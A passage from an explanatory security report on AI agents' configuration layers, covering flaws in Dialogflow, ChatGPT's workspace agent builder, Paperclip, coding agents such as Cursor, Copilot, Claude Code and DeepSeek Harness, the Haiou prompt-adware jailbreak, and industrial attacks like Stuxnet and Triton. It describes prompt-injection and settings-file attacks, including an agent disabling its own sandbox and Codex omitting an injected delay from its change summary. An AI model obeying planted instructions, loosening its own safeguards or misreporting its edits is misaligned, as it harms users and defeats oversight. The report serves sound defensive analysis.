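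The number of accounts worth stealing rises accordingly. Imagine ten agents with three editors each, none of them shared, and a 1% chance that an attacker steals any given account in a year. If the agents are isolated and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gains control of the store-card agent is

1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

If all ten agents share a writable environment, any of the thirty accounts will do:

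1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The figures are invented, but they show how the store-card agent's security depended on everyone who could edit any of the agents, not only on its own three editors.

The retailer could not have discovered this by checking its own settings, which were correct. Google ran the environment, and customers could neither see inside it nor control it. Reading the documentation would not have helped much either. According to the documentation, code blocks cannot make remote calls directly or contain objects that persist data, but Varonis made such calls and its replacement file persisted. The documentation is undated, so it may describe the service after the repair. Either way, a customer cannot tell from a documented limit whether the platform enforces it.

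VPC Service Controls failed in the same way. This Google Cloud feature sets up a perimeter around a customer's services to stop data from leaving. Code blocks ran in an environment outside the perimeter, so an agent that appeared to be inside it could still send data to any server on the internet.

Customers could have limited the damage by putting sensitive agents in separate projects, because agents shared an environment only within a project. This is somewhat less convenient, and few companies would have seen a reason to do it before July 2026. Customers still can't verify the fix themselves. Varonis writes that Google has fixed all the affected components but doesn't describe what changed, so it is unclear from its account whether each agent now has its own environment.

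In return for this dependence, customers got the repair without doing anything, unlike OpenClaw's owners, who had to install each update themselves.

### Why the customers' logs missed it

An intruder would have left few traces that a customer could find:

| Event | What the customer's logs would show |
|---|---|
| Someone updates a playbook | The account and the time, if the customer had switched on the right log |
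| The update adds harmful code | Not the exact change |
| The code alters the shared environment | Nothing |
| The harmful code causes an error | Possibly an error message |

Default settings partly explain the missing record of who edited a playbook. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that logs of administrative changes to resources are always on. Data Access logs record changes to data that users provide. Google leaves these off by default for nearly all its services because they can be very large, and customers who enable them may have to pay for the extra storage. Varonis tells customers to look for playbook updates among the "data write" entries, which belong to the Data Access logs. Google's system thus apparently treats a playbook as the customer's data, although its contents determine how the agent behaves.

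Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions* explain how to turn on these logs for Dialogflow. A company that turned them on only after reading about Rogue Agent would have no record of the earlier edits it needed to check.

Companies that already had the logs would have known that an account had updated a playbook and when, but not exactly what it changed. The intruder could then have restored the original code, so the console would have looked normal while the altered file kept running on Google's servers, which the customer's logs didn't cover.

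Varonis calls the attack "virtually undetectable", while The Hacker News describes it as hard but not impossible to catch, because the edits leave traces. An investigator might notice an update from an unfamiliar address, or from an account that rarely edits anything. A version history, of the kind that would have helped McKinsey, could also reveal code that somebody added and quickly removed, though not what the code did in the meantime.

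### ChatGPT's workspace agent builder

OpenAI's workspace agents do office tasks using an employee's connected apps, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive. Employees create them by describing what they want to an AI builder. In July 2026, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reported a flaw that let an outsider create such an agent inside a company.

The attacker didn't need an account there, only an employee who would click a link while logged in to ChatGPT. The employee also had to have access to workspace agents and at least one app already connected. Zenity Labs, the firm's research arm, classes the flaw as cross-site request forgery, an old type of web attack in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user didn't intend. The link contained instructions that the builder followed without asking for confirmation.

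In Zenity's demonstration, the builder created an agent that could read the employee's email and act through the connected apps. It switched off the requirement for human approval in Outlook and set the agent to run every five minutes, so the attacker could keep sending it new tasks by email. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent's reach depends on permissions in the connected systems, among other settings. The possible damage therefore depended on the employee, and an agent forged in a finance director's name would have been far more useful to a thief than one forged in an intern's.

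Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that could carry instructions, and that there is no evidence anyone abused it. This closes the route Zenity used, but Zenity also identified a deeper cause. The same conversation that describes an agent's task can change its approval rules. If builders still work that way, an attacker who finds another way to give a builder text could try the same attack. Requiring the employee to confirm any loosening of approvals on a separate page would protect better, because the builder could not click the button on the employee's behalf.

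### Paperclip

Paperclip is free software for running what its developers call "zero-human companies", in which AI agents divide up the work. It runs on an organisation's own server or a developer's laptop. In August 2026, *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) described three flaws that the security firm Oasis had found in the software.

The most serious vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10.0. It affected network-accessible installations that kept the default registration settings. Anyone could register without verifying an email address, then approve their own request for a more powerful credential. With that credential, an attacker could import an agent whose configuration specified a program for the server to run. The program ran with Paperclip's own privileges, which might include access to source code, stored credentials and other internal systems.

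Several missing access checks, also exploitable without a login, exposed some task data and technical details that would help an attacker. The remaining flaw affected developers' own machines, where Paperclip treated every local request as coming from an administrator, much as OpenClaw had. A malicious web page could exploit this to run programs on the machine. Layani's article says the attack needed no user interaction, but Layani's fuller technical report correctly lists it as required, because the developer had to open the page.

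Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports that version 2026.416.0 fixed the two flaws in networked installations and version 0.3.1 fixed the one on developers' machines. Oasis doesn't mention any real attacks, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) shows that the worst flaw had been public since April, so anyone who had not updated by August had been exposed for months. Infosecurity Magazine notes that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, another tool for building agents, within 20 hours.

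Paperclip's developers let only administrators create a new company, but they required less authority to import one, which has the same result. Google made a comparable mistake in Dialogflow. NIST's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026) describes a separate flaw, patched on 15 March 2026, that let a user with certain roles take over a whole project by importing a malicious playbook. The official records for both products list the same fault, missing authorisation. In both products, an imported file could contain instructions that the software would carry out, as well as data. Paperclip now requires an administrator to import a new company, and later changes let it hold imported agents for approval before they run.

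## Coding agents: project files that change settings and permissions

Imported files gave attackers a way into Paperclip and Dialogflow, and programmers import such files whenever they download a project. Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot work inside a project folder, where they read and edit code and run programs. They also look in that folder for files that control how they work.

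*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security firm Check Point, explains that Claude Code keeps some settings inside the project so that everyone who downloads it works with the same ones. But anyone who can contribute to the project can change those settings, and a stranger's project comes with the stranger's settings. The folder the agent works on therefore also helps control the agent. According to the report, programmers tend to see these settings files as background information and rarely review them as strictly as code.

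### Files that advise and files that the program obeys

Some project files contain plain-language instructions, such as to run the tests before finishing. The agent's software passes this text to the model, which may follow it, misread it or refuse. Microsoft's guidance for its code editor, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, warns that instructions guide the model but "aren't an enforcement boundary". An instruction file therefore can't guarantee that the agent will avoid an action a company forbids or take one an attacker wants.

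An instruction file can still do harm. Researchers at NVIDIA built a malicious library, a package of code that a project depends on, and had it write an instruction file for Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left this out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little risk, because a malicious library is already dangerous. That is mostly right, but the delay was in the project's own code, so it could remain after someone removed the library.

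Settings files are different because the program around the model applies them directly. They can list actions that need no approval, or name programs to start when a session opens. In Claude Code, for example, a "hook" is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. Anthropic designed hooks for steps that should always happen, whatever the model does, so an attacker who can write a hook can rely on it to run too. If the hook starts a harmful program when the session opens, the model has not yet read anything, so its resistance to prompt injection offers no protection.

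If an agent can edit its own settings files, an attacker who deceives the model once can use it to change those settings, as in the example of the retailer's refund limit.

### Seven flaws in four products

Several of the flaws below involve tool servers, separate programs that give an agent extra tools. A settings file specifies how to start them, so changing the file can start a different program.

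| Product | What a file or setting could change | What the user had to approve | Severity (out of 10) | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The program behind a tool server already in use | Only the original version | 7.2 | Version 1.3, July 2025 |
| Cursor | The list of tool servers, through a new settings file | Nothing | 8.5 | Version 1.3.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | Approval rules and tool servers | Nothing before the change took effect | 7.8 | August 2025 |
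| Claude Code | Programs that run when a session opens | A general prompt to trust the folder | 8.7 | August 2025 |
| Claude Code | Which tool servers start without asking | Nothing | 8.7 | September 2025 |
| Claude Code | The server that receives the user's requests and key | Nothing | 5.3 | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek Harness | The agent's own sandbox and approval prompts | Nothing | 9.4 | August 2026 |

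The scores come from different bodies, so small differences between them mean little.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the user's approval to a tool server's name and did not check whether the command behind the name had changed. Somebody with write access to a shared project could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with a malicious one. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute, notes that an attacker who could already write files on the user's machine could do the same. Cursor released a fix 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw, and now even one added space triggers a new approval prompt.

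INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) explains that the other Cursor flaw let the agent create a new settings file without approval, although it needed approval to edit an existing one. If a project had no such file, planted text could cause the model to create one. The security firm Tenable reports that nobody exploited either flaw before its disclosure.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, an August 2025 account by one of the company's security researchers, explains that the editor let users keep or undo Copilot's edits only after the files had changed on disk. If an edited file held settings, the editor could load them before the user had decided. Johann Rehberger used this to switch off approval for the agent's later actions. GitHub responded by preventing the agent from editing files outside the project and preparing a confirmation step for sensitive files inside it.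 MITRE's official record of the vulnerability, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), links to Rehberger's work and lists a fix for Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft editor. A US government assessment added the next day recorded no exploitation.

The three flaws in Claude Code all involved the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a folder. In the first, the prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected a second question before any hook ran, but the hook ran as soon as they accepted. In the second, a project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, which started before the user answered the trust prompt. In the third, the settings could redirect Claude Code's requests, along with the user's API key, to another server before the user answered.

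Anthropic fixed the first flaw with a clearer warning and the others by making the software wait for the user's answer. The fixes came 19 to 61 days after Check Point reported the flaws. The flaw that let attackers steal a key took the longest to fix. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* scores it at 5.3, which looks low for a team that keeps shared files in Anthropic's cloud, because Donenfeld and Vanunu used one key in their own test account to read files uploaded with another. The flaws with higher scores compromised a single developer's machine.

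Some flaws let an agent loosen its own restrictions. *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports one in the default installation of DeepSeek Harness, a free tool for running coding agents. An agent that had read an attacker's text could turn off its sandbox without the user seeing an approval prompt. OX Research, the firm that found the flaw, confirmed this by giving two sessions the same command to write outside the project folder. Only the session that had changed its sandbox setting succeeded. Even when the sandbox worked, it restricted only writing and did not stop an agent from reading other files or using the network, so an attacker looking for secrets may not have needed the flaw.

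An attacker had to deceive the model to exploit three of the seven flaws: those in Cursor's new settings file, Copilot and DeepSeek Harness. A model more resistant to deception would not have stopped attacks using the other four, but those attacks required either write access to a project the victim already used or a victim willing to open the attacker's project. The flaws therefore don't show that attacking configuration was always easier than deceiving the model.

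### Haiou: advertising through trusted instructions

Researchers found those flaws and reported them to the developers, but Haiou is a package that its author distributed to the public, apparently for profit. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Check Point's discovery of it. Haiou is a free jailbreak that people deliberately install in Codex, with instructions meant to get around the model's safety training. It also adds to the global instructions that Codex reads in every session, so that a simple greeting makes the agent advertise a paid gateway to AI models.

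Check Point calls this "prompt adware". Haiou shows its advertisements without conventional malicious code, using only sentences in a file that Codex trusts. As with Lilli's prompts, a security tool that looks for suspicious programs would find little. Check Point thinks the jailbreak is probably a way to find customers for the gateway (The Hacker News, *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit*, 2026). Codex isn't officially available in mainland China, so people there who want it may be willing to pay an intermediary.

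It is hard to judge how many people Haiou reached. Its author put it on GitHub on 10 July 2026. By early November, 403 users had starred it, 77 had made their own copies, and another free tool for configuring Codex included it. None of this shows how many people installed it, and nobody has published what the advertising earned.

Check Point did not see Haiou steal anything and has no evidence that the gateway is malicious. Drimel worries that the same method could quietly bias an agent's technical advice. An advertisement in reply to "hello" is easy to notice, but a programmer might never question an agent that always recommended one supplier's database.

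Haiou is good evidence that people outside research laboratories already alter agents' configuration for gain. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't matter, because Haiou relies on the model following an injected instruction. When Check Point tried that instruction on Claude Code, the agent identified it as prompt injection and declined to follow it. Haiou's users had also chosen to weaken their agent's defences by installing a jailbreak.

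### Asking the user to trust the folder

The usual protection against a malicious project is a prompt that asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. VS Code introduced such a prompt in 2021. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2021), trusting a folder allows automatic tasks to run, enables debugging and extensions, and applies all the project's settings. An untrusted folder opens in a restricted mode for reading and editing.

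A trust prompt works well against projects that attack as soon as someone opens them. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reports that Cursor came with this feature turned off, so a project could start a program on the user's machine the moment it was opened. Claude Code's trust prompt now serves the same purpose, since Anthropic's later fixes make everything wait for it.

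After the user agrees, though, the prompt offers no protection. One answer covers all the settings, including any the user hasn't read. VS Code also lets people trust a parent folder and everything inside it with one click, so a programmer who does this for a general downloads folder may never see the question again. According to GitHub, restricted mode disables Copilot's chat, so anyone who wants the agent's help checking an unfamiliar project has to trust the project first.

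The wording of the trust prompt varies between agents. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) compares four coding agents that run in a text terminal. All four preselected "yes" and started a project's tool servers once the user trusted the folder. Google's Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor gave a general warning about them, and Claude Code and Copilot didn't mention them. An earlier version of Claude Code had offered to trust the folder without starting its servers, but Anthropic removed this option in version 2.1.

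Anthropic declined to treat Adversa AI's finding as a vulnerability, because in its view a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there but argues that the consent isn't informed. Adversa AI has the better argument on informed consent, because the prompt referred to files "here" and didn't mention that a tool server could read any file the user could.

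Even well-worded permission prompts may not help if people see too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take some other action. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

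The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing many prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, which fits the idea that people stop reading questions when the answer is nearly always yes. Users do read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People may give a folder-trust prompt more thought because it appears less often than a command prompt, but Anthropic didn't test this.

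The automated check doesn't replace the trust prompt. It examines actions that the model requests, so it would probably miss a tool server that starts with the session without any request from the model.

Asking users less often whether they trust a folder might help. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reports that a member of the VS Code team proposed dropping the question for system and temporary folders and rewording one of the options. He doubted that VS Code would open everything in restricted mode, because that would confuse users and change the product too much. Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips the trust prompt entirely when it runs unattended in a release (CI/CD) pipeline, so better wording would not help there.

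### Settings that only an administrator can change

An organisation can also take the decision away from the user. Claude Code accepts an administrator's settings file, stored outside any project. Adversa AI explains that this file overrides the project's settings, the user's own settings and options typed at start-up. If the administrator turns off projects' tool servers, no downloaded file can turn them back on. An individual can set up the same protection on their own machine.

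If twenty of the retailer's programmers open the same malicious project, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing to trust it, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands far less than 90% of the time. An administrator's block on tool servers protects all twenty programmers from attacks through those servers, even if they choose to trust the project.

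Such settings also limit how far users can loosen their own permissions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of command-line users have written rules that allow any command or something almost equivalent. An administrator can fix the starting permission mode for a whole company.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since some projects need their tool servers. Adversa AI suggests letting the administrator list the permitted ones by name. That is a reasonable compromise, but it would repeat Cursor's mistake if the software checked only the name. A malicious project could then give its own server a name from the list, so approval should cover the command as well.

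Administrators also need to know which agents enforce their rules. Microsoft warns that Claude and Codex, which can also run inside VS Code, can't enforce the controls that a company sets for Copilot. VS Code therefore disables both agents where those controls apply. An administrator can make an exception, but the agents still won't enforce the controls. Even for Copilot, a policy that bars a tool from automatic approval doesn't guarantee that a person will confirm each use.

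Administrators can loosen restrictions through central settings as easily as they can tighten them. Garner Health, which uses Claude Code, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An intruder with the administrator's account could push a harmful change just as widely, so that account needs stronger protection than any programmer's.

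## Industrial control systems: Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Power stations, refineries and waterworks had a configuration and control layer long before AI agents did. Instead of a model, they have controllers, which are small computers that operate valves, pumps and motors. An intruder who can reprogram a controller, or send it commands in an operator's name, can misuse the plant without persuading anyone. Intruders have done this several times since the late 2000s, and investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of which safeguards failed.

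### The layers of a plant

In a boiler that makes steam for a turbine, the fire, water and steam are the physical process. A controller reads the sensors many times a second and adjusts the valves and burners to keep the pressure and temperature within limits.

Controllers normally have no screen or keyboard, so operators follow the process from a control room, using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which displays readings and passes on commands. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a German specialist in industrial control, points out that SCADA is only a front end and that the controllers move the valves. Engineers write the controllers' programs on a separate machine, the engineering workstation, which is usually an ordinary Windows computer with the manufacturer's software on it. The workstation does roughly what a control panel does for an AI agent. Langner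 calls these workstations a prime target because they lead straight to the controllers.

Dangerous plants also have a safety system with its own controllers. It does nothing while the process is normal, but if the boiler's pressure passes a dangerous limit, it cuts off the fuel without waiting for anyone's approval, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power in a house. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that intruders who want total control of a process will typically need to disable the safety system.

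### Stuxnet: false readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has confirmed this.

Langner's analysis of the code shows that two versions of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges in different ways. The usual account, in which the centrifuges spun too fast while the operators watched a recording of normal readings, combines the two. The earlier version, which somebody submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007 without anyone recognising it, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control-room screens and any automatic alarms. The later version, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010, changed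 the centrifuges' speed and replayed nothing. While it ran, the controllers' normal program stopped updating its figures, so a screen showing the speed would have stayed at the last value. That would have looked right because centrifuges normally turn at a constant speed.

Supervision failed in both versions because the operators' information came from the controllers that the attackers had altered. An operator with false readings can make sensible decisions and still not prevent the damage. Even a crude independent measurement helps more than extra screens and alarms that all depend on the same controller. The later version sometimes slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

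How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. With 164 centrifuges per cascade, that is about 1,800 machines. Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable, and failure rates could reach 10% a year, or about 15 a month among 1,800 machines. An attack that only doubled the failure rate might therefore have passed for bad manufacturing, though one that broke hundreds of centrifuges within weeks would stand out.

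Langner thinks the attackers originally wanted the slower effect, wearing out the centrifuges early while hiding the cause. He also warns that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that something else could have caused the losses. If he is right about the motive, the attackers' wish for secrecy limited the harm. Iran's stock of replacements also limited it, as did its protection system, which isolated broken centrifuges so that the others could keep running. The earlier version of Stuxnet took over that system, but the later version did not.

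After Stuxnet, companies put much of their effort into antivirus software, security updates and air gaps, which keep a control network disconnected from all others. Langner thinks they misunderstood the attack. Stuxnet could cross an air gap on a USB stick, and its first version could arrive in a configuration file that an engineer opened, much as a malicious project reaches a coding agent.

### Ukraine, 2015: intruders at the operators' controls

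On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts. E-ISAC shares threat information among North American electricity companies, and SANS is a security training organisation.

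The intruders caused the blackout by using the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers at 27 or more substations. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that the malware blamed in early reports only helped the intruders to get in and later slowed the repairs. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, had stolen staff passwords, and had learned to use three different control programs. Remote logins apparently didn't require two-factor authentication, and nobody seems to have continually monitored the control networks for unusual activity.

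The equipment worked as designed. A breaker opens on a valid command whether an operator or an intruder sends it, just as a model processes an edited system prompt like any other.

The intruders also made recovery difficult. They locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers, and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have switched the power back on remotely even from a repaired control room. At one or more companies, they scheduled the backup power supply to cut out and flooded the customer telephone line with thousands of calls.

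Staff limited the harm by working the breakers by hand, and power returned within hours. But the companies were still running their networks under constraints when American investigators reported in February.

E-ISAC and SANS recommend requiring confirmation for important commands, or limiting each workstation to part of the network so that an intruder who takes it over can black out only that part. They also point out that allowing only approved programs to run, a common precaution, would not have prevented the blackout, because the intruders used approved programs.

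CISA, the American cyber-security agency, advises companies in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is harder than planning for a breakdown. When equipment fails, operators can usually rely on the screens and switches that still work, but after an intrusion they can't be sure of any of them.

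CISA based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American team could not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS also had malware samples and some logs, and rated the attack as confirmed. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, the safety system shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News, which reconstructed the incident from interviews and unpublished documents, reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens. Investigators then discovered malware, later named Triton, that had compromised at least six of the safety controllers.

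This was the second shutdown. In June, a safety controller had stopped part of the plant for no obvious reason. Its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted, and the intruders had about two more months before the second shutdown.

Safety systems are valuable because they fail independently of the ordinary controls. Suppose that a refinery's controls let the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and that the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the expected rate of explosions is

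0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.

An intruder can cause both failures together by disabling the safety system and then raising the pressure. If that happens once in fifty years, the expected rate rises from 0.001 to 0.021 explosions a year, or one about every 48 years. These figures are invented, but Petro Rabigh faced this kind of danger because the intruders had also reached the plant's ordinary control system. A US government report quoted by SecurityWeek warned that degrading both systems at once could physically harm people, property or the environment.

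The intruders may not have intended an explosion. E&E News's sources believed that they meant to keep their access and wait. American prosecutors later indicted an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally, and that a fault they caused led to both shutdowns.

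That fault and the design of the controllers limited the harm. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, explained that a check between redundant units had failed and the controllers had responded by shutting the process down, as reported in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. If the controllers had kept the process running after the failed check, the intruders might have gone unnoticed until they used their access.

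The attack also depended on a physical key switch on each controller, which had one position for normal running and another, "program", that let engineers change the software. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program". Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes a US government report that Triton, once installed, could change a controller whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back would not have stopped it. Apparently the controller's software read the switch's position, and the switch did not physically break a circuit, so altered software could ignore it.

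Schneider Electric advised customers not to leave controllers in "program" mode when nobody was configuring them. It at first said it had no evidence that Triton exploited a flaw in its products, but later found that the attackers had used a previously unknown one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told plants to remove and secure the key that sets a controller's mode, and to show operators an alarm whenever a controller was in "program" mode. Without an alarm, operators in the control room could easily miss a key left in that position.

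Petro Rabigh stayed down for more than a week. In 2022 the FBI warned that safety systems from any manufacturer would probably remain targets.

Triton attacked the system that protected people at Petro Rabigh from toxic gas and explosions. Automation World calls Triton the first malware to target a safety system directly. An earlier version of Stuxnet had already attacked a protection system at Natanz, but that system was there mainly to keep fragile machines running.

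### Default passwords and a disputed intrusion

Stuxnet and Triton each required expert knowledge of a particular plant, but the hackers who took over controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, in November 2023 needed very little. Water utilities and other owners had connected the controllers to the internet and left the default password unchanged. The hackers put an anti-Israel message on the screen of a controller that regulated water pressure near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the utility switched to manual operation and kept the water flowing. The US government linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Unitronics released software that made owners change the password.

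The hackers seem to have wanted publicity more than damage, which probably limited the harm as much as the manual controls did. Many owners had made the same mistake with the same product, as with OpenClaw's panels.

Reports of attacks on industrial control systems can be wrong, and one from Oldsmar, a small city in Florida, may have been. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder at the city's water plant had raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in small amounts to treat water, to more than a hundred times its normal level. An operator noticed and immediately changed it back. For two years, security writers used Oldsmar as a standard example of an attack on a water plant. In 2023 the former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

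### Poland, 2025: an attack mistaken for an accident

On the morning of 29 December 2025, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so staff wrongly assumed the contractors had made an error and reported the stoppage only for information.

CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer security incidents, knew of other attacks that day and investigated anyway. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 after more than three months of work, concludes that intruders had stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password. The team's earlier *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) describes the day's other attacks.

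| Target | What the attackers did | Effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged controllers and communication devices | Grid operators lost contact with the sites and could not control them remotely | The farms could generate electricity without the connection |
| A heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers | Tried to erase data across its network | No interruption to heating | Security software blocked the malware |
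| A heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people | Stopped and locked controllers | A short stoppage, with no loss of heat or electricity to customers | Operators reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups |

The attacks took place during snowstorms and low temperatures in Poland, and CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson. No customer lost heat or power. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The farms were small parts of a large system, which limited the possible damage to the grid regardless of their computer security.

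The farms themselves had poor security. Many devices still had default passwords, and companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. Where an operator's computer had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and left the computer undamaged. Some controllers could also check whether an update came from the manufacturer, but owners had to switch this feature on, and none had. Even with it on, attackers could have used a known flaw to bypass it in versions that lacked a later fix.

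The intruders reached the smaller heat plant through a private mobile-data network that a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. A misconfiguration allowed any device on that network to connect to any other, and one of the plant's controllers still had its default password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a network to get in. It found that the same misconfiguration is common in Poland and thinks it is widespread abroad.

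Restoring the controllers from backups got the plant running sooner but erased their logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The staff began the repairs at about 7:30 a.m., when they still believed a contractor had made an error. The intruders were active in the network until about 10:10.

CERT Polska reports that the infrastructure behind the attacks overlaps heavily with that of a hacking group known as Dragonfly or Berserk Bear. American prosecutors have charged three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with taking part in the group's earlier campaigns. The group had spied on energy companies for years, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

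### How far the defences go

Separating networks is the most common defence, and it often fails because the separation is incomplete. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders came through a poorly configured firewall. In Poland, grid operators required commands to energy sites to travel over a simple serial connection, which made it harder to attack the operators from a compromised wind farm. But they set no rule for the administration page of the router that carried the connection. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust a private network no more than the internet if they can't check how its owner has configured it.

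A data diode provides stronger separation. This hardware device lets information travel in only one direction, so a plant can send its readings to an office but nobody can send anything back. CISA recommends diodes for people who only need to watch a process, and warns against relying on "read only" permissions set in software, because an intruder may be able to change them. A diode would also keep attackers from getting in through monitoring software, as they did with SolarWinds' customers. But nobody can run a plant through a diode, so it would not have suited Ukrainian operators who needed to switch substations remotely.

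A key switch has a similar advantage over a software setting, since a hacker in another country can't turn it. But somebody at the plant has to turn it for every legitimate change, and may leave it in the position that allows changes so as to avoid another trip. The Polish update check avoided that inconvenience, but it gave no protection unless owners enabled it.

An independent safety system also needs its own network and its own programming machines. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised that laptops used on other networks should always be cleaned before connecting to the safety network, and that staff should scan USB drives before using them there. Without such rules, an engineer could unknowingly carry malware from the ordinary controls to the safety controllers, and the two systems would no longer fail independently.

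Manual operation was the defence that worked most often, in Ukraine and at Aliquippa. It requires equipment that works by hand and staff who know how to operate it that way. An electricity company that had replaced its field crews with remote control would have recovered more slowly. E-ISAC and SANS therefore recommend that companies rehearse cutting off remote access, keep spare devices, and store clean copies of the controllers' programs where an intruder can't alter them.

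### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Industrial plants change slowly. Langner estimates they take about ten years to adopt a new technology, because owners wait until others have proved it. A controller can run the same program for months, so locking it causes little inconvenience and any change is suspicious. E-ISAC and SANS note that defenders should quickly spot a software update outside scheduled downtime. Companies revise their agents far more often, as McKinsey did with Lilli's prompts and xAI with Grok's. If staff had to turn a key several times a day to unlock an agent's configuration, they would probably leave it unlocked. If every edit set off an alarm, they would soon treat the alarms as routine, like the approval requests that Claude Code's users nearly always accept.

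Physical processes also give defenders time to respond and evidence that something is wrong. Officials at Oldsmar said that the extra lye would have taken more than a day to reach anyone's tap, and centrifuges sound different when they slow down. An agent can send a refund or a confidential file in seconds, with no physical sign. Checking for safety is also easier in a physical plant, where a controller only has to compare a pressure with a fixed limit. Refunds can be checked against a limit in the same way, but no sensor can measure whether Lilli's advice to a consultant has become slightly biased.

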